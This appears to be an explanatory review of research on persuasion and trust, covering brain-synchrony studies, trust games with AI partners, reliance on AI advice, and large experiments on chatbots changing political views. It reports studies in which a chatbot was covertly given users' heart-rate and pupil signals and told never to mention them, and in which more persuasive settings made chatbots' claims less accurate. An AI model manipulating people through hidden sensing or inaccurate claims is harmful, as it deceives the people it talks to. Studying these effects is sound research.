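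### When brains respond in step

Many persuasive messages last for minutes, so they are hard to treat as single events. For these messages, researchers often measure inter-subject correlation, or synchrony. They correlate the changes in one person's brain activity during a film or speech with the average of everyone else's. High synchrony means that the message, rather than daydreams, shaped much of the activity.

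Synchrony has predicted several outcomes outside the laboratory. According to the review by Cohen and colleagues, EEG synchrony among people watching a television show was correlated with its minute-by-minute audience ratings, and synchrony during movie trailers predicted ticket sales. Technology Networks' *Brain Synch Study Assesses Effectiveness of Anti-alcohol Ads* describes an EEG experiment where greater similarity in viewers' brain activity during strong anti-alcohol videos was associated with later reductions in risky drinking. *Neural alignment during outgroup intervention predicts future change of affect towards outgroup* (Kluge, Somila and colleagues, 2024) reports that synchrony predicted a later change in feelings towards another social group.

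Two experiments on healthy eating from one research group point in opposite directions. In *Neural mechanisms of expert persuasion on willingness to pay for sugar*, Ntoumanis, Davydova and colleagues (2023) recorded EEG from 45 people who bid real money on sweets and household products, heard a seven-minute talk by a nutritionist on the dangers of sugar, and then bid again. Participants had reason to bid exactly what each product was worth to them, because one bid was drawn at the end and, if it was at least as high as a random price, the person bought the product at that price.

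Bids for sugary products fell after the talk, while bids for sugar-free and non-edible products did not change significantly. This is better evidence of persuasion than a rating, because the researchers measured the same people before and after the talk with money at stake, and the other products served as a comparison. People whose EEG more closely matched everyone else's tended to lower their sugar bids more (r = −0.29). The one-tailed p-value was 0.027, and a two-tailed test would give about 0.054.

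*Deciphering the neural responses to a naturalistic persuasive message* (Ntoumanis, Sheronova et al., 2024) reports a similar experiment using fMRI with 50 people. A healthy-eating talk again influenced bids, but this time people who resisted the talk showed more synchronised activity in several areas, including parts of the default mode network, which is more active at rest. This reversal makes the 2023 team's one-tailed test look riskier.

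EEG and fMRI may have picked up different things. In the EEG study, the strongest shared signals appeared over parts of the head consistent with seeing the same picture and hearing the same voice, so synchrony there may reflect how closely people listened. The default mode network is involved in remembering and imagining. In the fMRI study, people who accepted the advice may each have thought about their own meals, while those who resisted followed the talk more uniformly. This explanation was proposed after the fact, and neither experiment tested it. Using synchrony as a sign of persuasion, based on the EEG study, would have led to wrong conclusions about the people in the fMRI study.

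In the EEG study, researchers also trained a decoder to separate the 22 people whom the talk influenced most from the other 23. They tried it on 400 one-second stretches of the recording, and 87 gave significant results, against about 20 expected by chance. After correction for multiple testing, only two short periods remained significant, with accuracies of 65% and 69%. Both came while the nutritionist was promising clearer skin and lower blood pressure. Those accuracies are probably too high, because they are the best of 400 results.

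Other studies measure outcomes further from a changed mind. Cohen and colleagues scanned people who watched propaganda videos by the Islamist group ISIS, and 34 of them later rated how far each video "would help the militant group recruit". Higher ratings were associated with synchrony in the ventral striatum for videos about individual heroism, and with synchrony in mentalizing areas for videos about protecting a community. Because the participants were predicting the videos' effect on others, their ratings don't show that they were persuaded themselves.

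Synchrony does not always predict a message's success. In *Predicting entrepreneur fundraising success from focus group EEG data*, it had no significant correlation (0.13) with the money that business pitches raised. Another EEG measure, the difference in a slow rhythm called alpha between the left and right sides of the forehead, had a correlation of 0.66 with the money raised, compared with 0.46 for the viewers' own predictions. The reported p-values correspond to only about 14 pitches, so the confidence interval for 0.66 runs from about 0.2 to 0.9, and the EEG measure may have been no better than asking the viewers.

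### What carries over to a chatbot

All these methods rely on giving many people the same message. Researchers can average viewers' brain responses to an advertisement and compare the average with the product's sales. They can measure synchrony because everyone hears the same word at the same second. A chatbot writes a different reply to each person, so two users who discuss the same policy read almost none of the same text. Researchers then have no common message to score and cannot measure synchrony.

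Researchers could still use the methods above, unchanged, to scan people reading a fixed text written by an AI. That would miss any added effect of conversation, and in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed message by the same model. Researchers would also have to decide whether the brain signal should predict attitudes or behaviour, since the effects of AI conversation on the two were uncorrelated in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026).

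One search of PubMed and one of a large preprint server, both on 6 December 2026, found no brain-scan study of people in conversation with an AI that was trying to persuade them. Single searches can miss a study, but if any exist they are few. Researchers can already record brain activity during live persuasion. In *Persuader-receiver neural coupling underlies persuasive messaging and predicts persuasion outcome*, Li, Luo and colleagues put fNIRS caps on both people in live conversations about a survival exercise and related the coupling between the two brains to whether the persuader succeeded. A chatbot has no brain to record, so researchers studying AI persuasion would have to use the listener's activity alone.

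The closest experiment measured heart rate and pupil size instead of brain activity. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people wear virtual-reality headsets while OpenAI's language model GPT-4 Turbo argued against opinions they held. Each person had four conversations of six to eight minutes. In two of them, the model received the person's measurements after every turn, with instructions to infer their state, adapt its tone and never mention the signals. Participants learned about the sensing only after the first two conversations, one with the signals and one without.

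In those hidden conversations, people rated the chatbot's persuasiveness 3.75 out of 7 when it had the signals and 2.33 when it didn't. Across all four conversations, their opinions moved at least one point towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals and 12 of 46 without. The gap in ratings shrank to 0.33 points after participants learned about the sensing. Those conversations always came last, so either the disclosure or the order could be the cause.

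This is a randomised comparison with a measured change of opinion, which most of the brain studies lack. But it doesn't show that the chatbot interpreted people's bodily signals correctly. When the researchers withheld the signals, they also removed the instructions to infer a mood and choose a tone, and those instructions may explain some of the effect. With both the signals and the instructions, the chatbot asked fewer questions (68% of its replies contained a question mark, against 92%), so it may have persuaded people by being more assertive. A better control would keep the instructions but give the chatbot another person's heart rate. If that chatbot persuaded just as well, the signals would have contributed nothing.

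### Designing messages for a predicted brain response

A persuader might not need to scan its audience if software could predict how their brains would respond. Such software exists for images. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) describes a system that generates pictures to activate chosen brain regions, which its developers tested by showing the pictures to people in a scanner. *NeuroVolve* (2025) uses models of individual people's visual cortex and amygdala to adjust pictures towards a response that the user specifies. Neither study tests persuasion, since a picture can strongly activate the amygdala without changing anyone's opinion.

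Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay*, tested whether predicted brain responses forecast behaviour. They used TRIBE, a model trained on more than 500 hours of fMRI from over 700 people, which won a 2025 contest for predicting brain responses to video. For the first minute of each of 48 YouTube videos, they compared the strength of the predicted response, second by second, with YouTube's record of which moments viewers replayed. After they adjusted for position in the video, the average correlation was 0.06, with a confidence interval that included zero. The correlation for the soundtrack's loudness was similar, at 0.04. Predicted responses did not significantly predict views or likes either, although all the videos were already popular, which makes such a relationship harder to detect.

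In a more elaborate analysis, Sahu and Pandey trained a program to predict replays from the whole predicted brain map. On videos it had not seen, it did no better than a version that ignored the brain and guessed the average replay curve of the other videos; both reached a correlation of 0.47. The average curve predicts well because viewers tend to replay the same parts of most videos, such as the opening.

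These results don't rule out forecasts from real scans. TRIBE predicts activity only on the brain's outer surface, so it leaves out the nucleus accumbens, one of the reward areas in the mega-analysis. Sahu and Pandey also think a model trained to predict the typical brain smooths away the variation needed to forecast behaviour. Replaying a moment of a video is also very different from being persuaded by it.

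## What do trust games show about trust in AI?

Economists measure trust by giving people money and watching whether they hand it to someone who could keep it. Researchers have also tried this with a chatbot or robot as the recipient. In related experiments, people receive advice from an AI or a person, and researchers record how closely they follow it. Neither kind of experiment needs a brain scanner, so hundreds or thousands of people can take part.

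### How the game works

Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe published the standard trust game in 1995. As in the oxytocin study, the first player (the investor) sends money, the experimenter triples it, and the second player (the trustee) decides how much to return.

Suppose the investor has 100 points and sends 60. The trustee receives 180 and returns 90. The investor ends with 130 points (40 kept plus 90 returned) and the trustee with 90. Both have gained, since without the transfer the investor would have had 100 points and the trustee none. But the trustee could have kept all 180, leaving the investor with 40. The amount sent is the usual measure of trust because the investor gives up points that only the trustee can return.

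If the investor sends x points and the trustee returns a share r of the tripled sum, then

investor's final points = 100 + (3r − 1) × x

Sending money therefore pays only if the trustee returns more than a third of what they receive. An investor who cared only about average winnings would send all 100 points if they expected more than that and nothing if they expected less, so someone who sends 60 must also be weighing something else.

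How much an investor sends may depend on their tolerance for risk. Two investors may both think that the trustee will probably return half, but the more cautious one sends 30 points and the other sends 90. Investors may also send money out of generosity, because it is a cheap way to make someone else richer. Some people mind being cheated by a person more than losing the same sum by chance, which economists call betrayal aversion.

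Researchers can measure some of these motives separately. In 2004, the economist James Cox compared the trust game with a version in which the second player could not return anything. If an investor sends 20 points in that version and 60 in the trust game, only the extra 40 can reflect an expectation of repayment.

### Who receives a machine's winnings

A machine partner complicates a trust game because the investor has to guess how someone programmed it, and that guess may depend more on their opinion of the researchers than of AI. The investor also has to guess what happens to the money, since a chatbot cannot spend it.

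von Schenk and Klockmann (2024), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, reviewed the instructions of more than 160 experiments on cooperation with machines and found that they handled the machine's winnings in very different ways. According to Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social Preferences Towards Machines and Humans*, some experimenters have a human "token player" collect the winnings, some tell participants that nobody will receive them, and some don't mention the matter. In a follow-up experiment with 1,198 people, participants were more generous to a machine when they knew that a human would get its money. Their generosity was weak when the instructions left this out.

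The investor who sends 60 points to a person, 20 of them out of generosity, might therefore send only 40 to a machine whose winnings go to no one. A researcher who compared only the amounts sent would report a fall in trust, even though the investor's expectation of repayment had not changed. Generosity also affects work alongside machines. In *Rac(g)e Against the Machine?*, by Corgnet, Hernán-González and Mateo, people on team pay performed worse with robots than with other people, partly because they felt no altruism towards the robots.

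### Playing against ChatGPT

Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, dealt with the problem of who receives an AI's winnings by having ChatGPT decide on behalf of a real participant, who kept whatever it earned. Of the 3,552 people in the preregistered study, 2,905 played five economic games and the other 647 tried to tell ChatGPT's decisions from human ones. In the trust game, the sender had 5 units of money and could either keep them all or send 2, which were tripled to 6. The trustee could return anything from 0 to 6.

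74% of senders sent the money when a person would decide how much to return, compared with 62% when ChatGPT would decide. People also treated ChatGPT less favourably in the other four games. A person received the winnings in both cases, so the lack of a human recipient can't explain the gap. Generosity may still explain part of it, because participants said they cared less about equality when the AI decided for the other person.

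Participants were right to be cautious in the trust game, because the early version of ChatGPT that the researchers used returned little as a trustee. They couldn't have learned this during the experiment, because nobody told them how earlier rounds had turned out. In another game, the stag hunt, the same caution was a mistake. Each player earns 8 units if both cooperate, and a player who plays safe against a cooperator earns 5. ChatGPT always cooperated, but fewer people cooperated with it (70%) than with a person (76%).

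In a further condition, players could secretly let ChatGPT decide for them. They did so for 41% of decisions, and they expected others to do so too. If people had adjusted their trust to those odds, about 69% would have sent money (the weighted average of 74% for a human and 62% for ChatGPT). But people who were unsure about their partner behaved in every game much as people did towards a human. On the researchers' summary index of all five games, they scored 0.71, compared with 0.69 for people who knew their partner was human and 0.65 for those who knew it was ChatGPT.

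So people held back only when the instructions told them that an AI would decide. The experiment's format may have contributed to this. Participants who knew about the AI made each decision twice, once for a human partner and once for ChatGPT, which may have led them to think their answers should differ. Those who were unsure made each decision only once.

### What people believe about the machine's motives

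Samson and Zaleskiewicz (2026), in *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, varied what investors were told about the other player. Their 400 participants, a representative sample of Americans, each had 10 tokens and played one round. A short description presented the other player as a human or an AI agent, called them either a "partner" who "wants what's best for you" or an "opponent" who "wants what's best for them", and rated their skill at the game as 1 or 10 out of 10. The researchers describe the difference between partner and opponent as one of warmth, a term psychologists use for whether someone's intentions are friendly.

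On average, participants sent 5.58 tokens to humans and 4.89 to AI agents (p = 0.04). The whole gap came from the players described as opponents:

- **Partner who wants what's best for you:** 6.31 tokens to a human and 6.32 to an AI.
- **Opponent who wants what's best for them:** 4.85 tokens to a human and 3.47 to an AI.

Samson and Zaleskiewicz had predicted that warmth would matter more for human partners and competence more for AI. Instead, warmth mattered more for AI, and competence mattered about equally for both. The evidence that warmth mattered more for AI is modest (p = 0.04 again), and the finding needs replication because it contradicts the prediction. The skill rating is also ambiguous, since a skilled trust game player could be one who is good at keeping the money.

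A friendly manner had no such effect in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025). The experiment included 400 people in each of six countries: the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. Everyone chatted with GPT-4o for four or five minutes about everyday subjects such as food. Some participants got a chatbot with a human name and an informal style, some got one that was warm and asked friendly questions, and others got one with both sets of traits or neither. Participants then played a trust game with the chatbot, with the same rules as the 100-point example above.

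People rated the chatbot with both sets of features as more humanlike than the plain one, by 0.39 points on a five-point scale, and sent it more messages. But they entrusted the two versions with almost identical sums. The difference was 0.002 standard deviations, and the researchers could rule out one larger than 0.2. Bayes factors of 12 to 35 favoured no difference, which is much stronger evidence than a non-significant result alone. This fits the earlier distinction between seeing a partner as humanlike and trusting it. The effect may vary by country. The humanlike chatbot raised self-reported trust among Brazilians, and a version with only the human name and style lowered it among Japanese participants, but these findings are exploratory because only about 100 people in each country used each version.

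The instructions may explain why warmth affected the results in one study and not in the other. Samson and Zaleskiewicz told people what the other player wanted. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues told all participants that the AI was motivated to maximise its own points, which gave them good reason to expect nothing back, however friendly its conversation. Investors seem to have responded to the stated motive rather than to the tone. Neither study tested how people respond when a chatbot's friendliness is the only clue to its motives, as it often is outside a laboratory.

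### A promise from a robot

A promise is more direct evidence of a partner's intentions than a friendly tone. *Promises and trust in human–robot interaction* (Cominelli, Feri and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people believe a machine's promises. In 2019, 162 students at the University of Pisa each met one of three partners: a robot called FACE with a lifelike woman's face, a speaker box that lit up, or an actress wearing the robot's hair and clothes. All three spoke the same sentences in the actress's voice.

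The student could choose Out, which gave both players 5 euros, or In, which left the decision to the partner. The partner could then take 14 euros and leave the student with nothing, or take 10 euros and roll a die, which gave the student 12 euros unless it showed a 1. Rolling gave the student 10 euros on average, so In had a higher expected payoff than Out only if the partner was more than 50% likely to roll. Before the student chose, the partner said either something empty, such as "Good luck!", or something like "I will roll the dice".

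| Partner | Chose In after an empty message | Chose In after a promise | Chose In overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot (50 students) | 76% | 84% | 80% |
| Speaker box (64) | 74% | 79% | 77% |
| Actress (48) | 54% | 68% | 60% |

The promise made no significant difference for any of the three partners, but Cominelli and colleagues conclude that it increased trust in the robot among people who saw it as very human. That conclusion rests on 23 students. All 10 who heard a promise chose In, and so did 11 of the 13 who heard an empty message. If the promise had no effect, both refusals would fall in the empty-message group 31% of the time. The students also rated the robot's human likeness after choosing, so some may have rated it as more human because they had just decided to trust it.

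Students trusted both machines more than the actress, the opposite of what happened with ChatGPT. The actress had instructions to show no expression, which may have made her seem cold or strange. She also kept her winnings, which gave her an obvious reason to take the 14 euros, while a robot has no use for money. The paper doesn't report who received the robot's winnings or what participants believed about this.

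The students also wore a wristband that measured skin conductance, and here too arousal had no fixed relation to trust. Arousal was highest with the robot, but 79% of students chose In whether their arousal was high or low. With the speaker box, 64% of the more aroused students chose In, compared with 91% of the calmer ones.

### Weight of advice

Trust games leave out something people do with AI every day, which is to ask it a question and decide whether to believe the answer. Researchers often measure this with the weight of advice. A participant gives an answer, sees the advice, and can then revise the answer:

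weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, for example, Fu and Hanaki (2024) asked students what share of a fake news article a human had written, and gave them advice from GPT-4, other students or language experts. Suppose a student first says 30%, the adviser says 70%, and the student changes the answer to 46%. The student has moved 16 of the 40 points toward the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.4. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, 0.5 means moving halfway, and 1 means adopting the advice.

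The ideal weight depends on the adviser. If the student and the adviser make unrelated errors, the best weight is 0.5 when they are equally accurate, and 0.8 when the student's typical error is 20 points and the adviser's is 10 (20² divided by 20² + 10²). A student who gives both advisers a weight of 0.4 gives the better one only half the ideal weight. *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (University of Milano-Bicocca, 2026) describes research showing that people overvalue their own judgment and fall furthest short of the ideal weight with the best advisers. Equal weights for an AI and a human therefore don't show that people trust each as much as it deserves.

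The measure works only with numerical answers. When the choice is to accept or reject a recommendation, researchers instead count how often people accept it or change their minds, as in the Pepper experiment's influence score.

### Advice that loses value under an AI label

Several studies that varied the stated source of advice have found that people think less of it when they believe an AI wrote it. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed 2,280 people the same answers to medical questions about subjects such as colonoscopy and giving up smoking. Each participant read that the answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor working with an AI. People rated the answers as less reliable and less empathetic when they read that AI was involved. In the second of the two experiments, they were also less willing to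 follow the advice, by at least 0.31 standard deviations.

In that second experiment, participants could also save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the answers. 18.5% did so for the AI, 19.3% for the doctor and 22.9% for the combination, and the differences were not significant. Saving a link shows curiosity rather than trust, but the ratings alone would have suggested that people had no interest in the AI service. The participants were also judging advice to somebody else, so their own health was not at stake.

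Osborne and Bailey (2025), in *Me vs. the machine?*, measured separately how people react to the content of AI advice and to being told that AI wrote it. They first asked people whose advice they would prefer on ten topics, from 0 (strongly prefer AI) to 100 (strongly prefer a human). The rating was 46 for technology and 81 for relationships. The researchers then had ChatGPT and 95 people write advice about a dating problem. Readers who didn't know the source rated the quality of ChatGPT's advice at 6.02 and the human advice at 4.98. In a further study, everyone read ChatGPT's advice. Readers who knew the source rated its quality at 5.41, and those who believed another online worker had written it rated it at 5.74.

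The label thus lowered ChatGPT's score by about a third of a point, while its writing had raised it by a whole point. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different groups of readers, but the effect of the writing is an example of what a study misses when it varies only the label.

An AI label can also slow people down without changing what they decide. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025), 46 people in each of two experiments looked at X-rays, saw advice about whether a bone was broken, and pressed a key to agree or disagree. They took 90 milliseconds longer to respond to advice from an AI than to advice from other participants, and 47 milliseconds longer than to advice from radiologists. The AI label made no significant difference to agreement in the first experiment. In the second,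 people agreed with correct advice about unbroken bones 88% of the time when it came from the AI and 92% when it came from radiologists.

The researchers fitted a model in which a person responds once the evidence for an answer builds up to a threshold. The delay could come from evidence building up more slowly, which would suggest that people found the AI's advice less informative, or from a higher threshold, which would suggest caution. The results supported a higher threshold, clearly in the first experiment but only weakly in the second. Inferring caution from a slow response is still a reverse inference, but the model improves on raw reaction times because it tests caution against other explanations.

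### Advice that gains influence from AI

Other experiments have found the opposite. Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* reports that more than 1,300 teachers in Greece reviewed unfairly harsh grades that had supposedly come from an AI or from another teacher. Teachers were more likely to let the unfair grade stand when they thought an AI had given it. They may have thought that a machine marks more consistently, or found it easier to overrule a colleague whose mistakes they could imagine.

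In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), people chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every possible outcome. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of correct choices by more than 20 percentage points. When it promoted the worse fund, correct choices fell from 64% to 34%, according to Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026), which reports 3,700 participants. Human advisers paid by the researchers to promote a fund also influenced people, but significantly less.

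Some participants learned that a bank had provided the chatbot and had a financial interest in the answer, but the chatbot influenced them as much as it did the others. In the trust game, telling people that an AI looked after its own interests sharply reduced how much they sent. Those investors had no other information to judge by, whereas the chatbot gave reasons, and a plausible reason can persuade people even when they know the source is biased.

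The teachers presumably responded to the source, since they were reviewing a grade and not an argument. The fund experiment, by contrast, compared real conversations, so the chatbot's advantage over human advisers may have come from what it wrote, how much it wrote or how quickly it replied, as well as from any trust in AI.

Trust ratings also don't always predict how much advice influences people. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett) found that people rated human advisers as more trustworthy than a language model but changed their moral judgments just as much after advice from either. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Vanessa Cheung, 2026), people discussed a donation with a chatbot, another person, or nobody. They rated the chatbot as more trustworthy, more convincing and more sycophantic than the human adviser,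 but donations were the same in all three conditions.

One proposed explanation for the disagreements is the reader's role. The American Marketing Association's *When consumers prefer human advice over AI and what policymakers should know* summarises a meta-analysis in which people who had to decide whether to act on advice strongly preferred it from a human, while people who only judged the advice had little or no such preference. That pattern holds on average across many studies, but not in the ones above. Reis and colleagues found a penalty for AI among bystanders, and the fund investors, who had to act, followed the chatbot more than the human.

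Differences in study design and task explain these results better. When the words are the same and only the label changes, people tend to rate text labeled as AI-written lower, especially on personal subjects such as health and love. When the AI writes its own advice, the content can matter more than the label. When people are unsure of the right answer, as they may be about funds or another teacher's grading, they have less reason to overrule the AI.

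### What a costly choice can and cannot show

A trust game shows whether a person took the risk of sending money to a partner, which a brain scan leaves open. If the researchers also assigned people at random to a human or an AI partner, a reliable difference in the amounts sent must come from the partner or its description. Such a difference supports the claim that trust, as behaviour, depends on whether the partner is an AI. Researchers still have to infer why people sent the money, and *Propensity to trust in Large Language Models* notes that such games capture only a narrow part of trust.

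The sums were very small, however. Each token in the warmth experiment was worth one penny, so the average gap between human and AI partners was about two-thirds of a penny. Larger stakes might change the size of the gap and even reverse it. Samson and Zaleskiewicz cite an experiment by Fahnenstich and colleagues in which people trusted human and AI advisers equally when the risk was low, but trusted the AI more when the risk was high.

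Most of these experiments also measured a single decision, so participants had no chance to learn from the result. Real users see a chatbot succeed and fail many times, and may react differently to its failures than to a person's. Samson and Zaleskiewicz describe a study of hiring decisions in which a breach of trust damaged a human adviser's standing more than an automated system's, much as false alarms did at the luggage scanner. Finding out what happens over weeks of use requires studies that follow the same people.

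Most importantly, trust games don't measure whether the trust is deserved. Sending more money to an AI, or following its advice more often, is good only if the AI repays the money or gets the answer right. Chiara Marcoccia, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro tested the effect of bad AI advice in five experiments with 3,132 people, described in PCWPlus' *A téves AI-tanácsoktól háromszor pontatlanabbak lettek az emberek*. They asked hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's shirts in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and gave some participants advice from an AI that was regularly wrong. *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) reports that with the advice, accuracy fell from 27% to 9% and the share of "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3%. The participants also became more than twice as confident. A study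 that measured only how much people relied on the AI would have counted this as a success for the AI.

A trust game could test calibration in the same way. Researchers would have people play several rounds with two AI trustees, one that returns half of what it receives and one that returns a tenth, and show them each trustee's record. If people's trust were calibrated, they would soon send much more to the first. An investor who kept sending 60 points to each would gain 30 per round from the first and lose 42 to the second.

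## What do experiments show about AI changing people's minds?

In the advice experiments, people answered a question and could use or ignore an AI's suggestion. A persuasive chatbot instead argues for a position somebody else chose, often one the listener opposes. Researchers have tested such chatbots in experiments with up to tens of thousands of people.

### How a persuasion experiment isolates cause

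Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot can persuade people to support charging drivers to enter city centres. They recruit 2,000 people, who each rate the policy from 0 (strongly oppose) to 100 (strongly support). A computer randomly assigns half of them to talk to a chatbot instructed to argue for the charge. The other half talk to the same chatbot about gardening, as a placebo. Everyone then rates the policy again.

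In this invented example, the average rating rises from 45 to 57 among people who heard the argument and from 45 to 47 in the placebo group. The effect is 12 − 2 = 10 percentage points. The placebo group's two-point rise might come from thinking about the question for longer or from a news story that day. Without that group, the researchers would have attributed all 12 points to the chatbot. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. If people had picked their own conversation, those who picked politics might have been more willing to change their minds.

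A ten-point average effect could mean that everyone moved by 10 points, or that a fifth of the group moved by 50 and the rest not at all. It doesn't mean that one person in ten changed sides. The figure is also an estimate. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 8 to 12 with 2,000 people, and from about −8 to 28 with 22.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

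*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants talked with one of 19 language models, which argued for one of 707 political positions. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers varied the model, its training and its instructions to find out which most affected how persuasive it was.

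| Change | Points added to the average effect |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a fixed 200-word message | 2.9 (GPT-4o), 3.6 (GPT-4.5) |
| Instructions to supply facts and evidence instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Software that picks the reply it predicts will persuade best | 2.3 (open models), 0.6 (commercial models) |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Tailoring the argument to the person | 0.4 |

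The fixed messages alone moved opinions by six to seven points. A month after a conversation with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained, so a nine-point shift would have shrunk to between three and four points.

The most persuasive chatbots made the most factual claims. Across instructions, each extra claim that a fact-checker could test was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. The number of claims explained about 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions. Methods that psychologists recommended, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, were less persuasive than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

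Chatbots tended to be less accurate under more persuasive settings. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive settings would move opinions by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

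Falsehoods themselves may not persuade people, since a model that produces more claims may simply make more mistakes. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it was no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

### Debate champions and professional canvassers

Some of the same researchers then compared AI with skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments that matched 6,923 people live with either an AI or a human persuader. In the first three, the persuaders argued for one of ten British policies, and a placebo group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to 56 competitive debaters, including four world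 champions.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. In the coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. After the coaching they used more facts, but their one-point gain over their earlier performance was not significant. Among people who had initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader.

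The AI wrote replies averaging 294 words in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to type 54 words. To test whether this mattered, the researchers limited the AI to about the debaters' length and speed. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with a difference of 0.0 points and a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6. Because the researchers assigned people at random to the limited AI or the normal one, the length and speed of its replies must account for most of its lead.

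They attribute the lead more specifically to the number of factual claims, which fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation when they slowed the AI. This explanation is less certain, because slowing the AI also changed the length of its messages, the pauses between them and how human it seemed. The experiment also required people to type, and debaters talk much faster than they type, so they might do better in a spoken debate.

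The fourth experiment used money because changing an opinion rating costs people nothing. After talking with an AI or with one of 18 canvassers from a fundraising firm, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a placebo conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. The canvassers' firm had raised money for that charity for seven years, so the comparison is largely fair to them, although they had to fundraise by text message. Giving away part of an unexpected £1 is also much easier than signing up for a monthly payment.

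### Experiments with no gain from conversation or tailoring

Not every study has found that conversation makes AI more persuasive. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, one on immigration and one on schools, each with about 1,800 Americans. GPT-4 argued against each person's view in one of four ways: a general message, a message tailored to the person's traits and beliefs, a six-turn debate, or a six-turn interview that drew out the person's own reasons for changing their mind.

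The messages and debates moved opinions by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and none was clearly better than the general message. The interview often moved them least. The experiments were large enough to reliably detect differences of about two points, so they should have shown a gain from conversation as large as the one in the British experiments.

The amount of information may explain the disagreement. When Argyle and colleagues summarised the main argument that GPT-4 made to each person, the summaries were much the same in all four conditions. If a conversation persuades mainly by adding claims, six turns on the same argument would add little. The British chatbots were also newer, and many were told to use as many facts as they could. An experiment could test this by comparing a conversation with a fixed message containing exactly the same claims.

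Results on tailoring arguments to individuals also conflict. In an experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 debated people after receiving basic personal information about them. When either GPT-4 or a human debater was clearly more convincing, GPT-4 won 64.4% of the time, according to the Italian research institute FBK. The magazine Reason reports that human debaters gained nothing from the same information.

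The British experiments, which were much larger than Salvi's, tested three methods of tailoring, and none added more than one point to an average effect of 8.5 points. Their estimate of the gain from tailoring is also more precise, with a confidence interval of 0.2 to 0.6 points, so tailoring probably helps a little. Salvi's experiment may have overstated the gain because of the winner's curse, the tendency of small studies with significant results to overestimate effects, or tailoring may matter more in a formal debate.

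### Changing only the label

People can also be persuaded differently when they believe they are talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to a chatbot and others to another participant, but a language model wrote every reply. It was instructed to argue for the opposite of each person's initial view. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

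In pilot studies, people said that an AI was harder to persuade than a person, often because they thought its position was fixed in its code. Tomaino proposes that people enjoy changing someone's mind and make less effort when they think they can't. Arguing back also makes people think of new reasons for their own view, which strengthens it. Someone who doesn't argue with a chatbot therefore has fewer new reasons to resist its arguments.

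The researchers tested this claim about a mental process without a scanner, by counting signs of counter-arguing in what people typed: open disagreement, negations, words such as "but" and "however", and reasons in defence of their own position. All four were rarer when people thought they were talking to an AI. A typed objection is itself a counter-argument, unlike activity in a brain area. The word counts are still imperfect, because people can object silently and can use "but" when agreeing, as in "I used to think so, but you've convinced me".

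The counts alone also don't show which came first. Someone who already agrees with the chatbot has nothing to object to, so fewer objections could be a result of persuasion instead of its cause. The researchers therefore changed the conditions that were supposed to produce the effect, as Tomaino explains:

- When they told people that the AI could change its mind, people argued with it more and its advantage shrank.
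- When they gave people the goal of persuading their partner, the same thing happened.
- When people received a one-way message that they couldn't answer, the AI label no longer gave any advantage.

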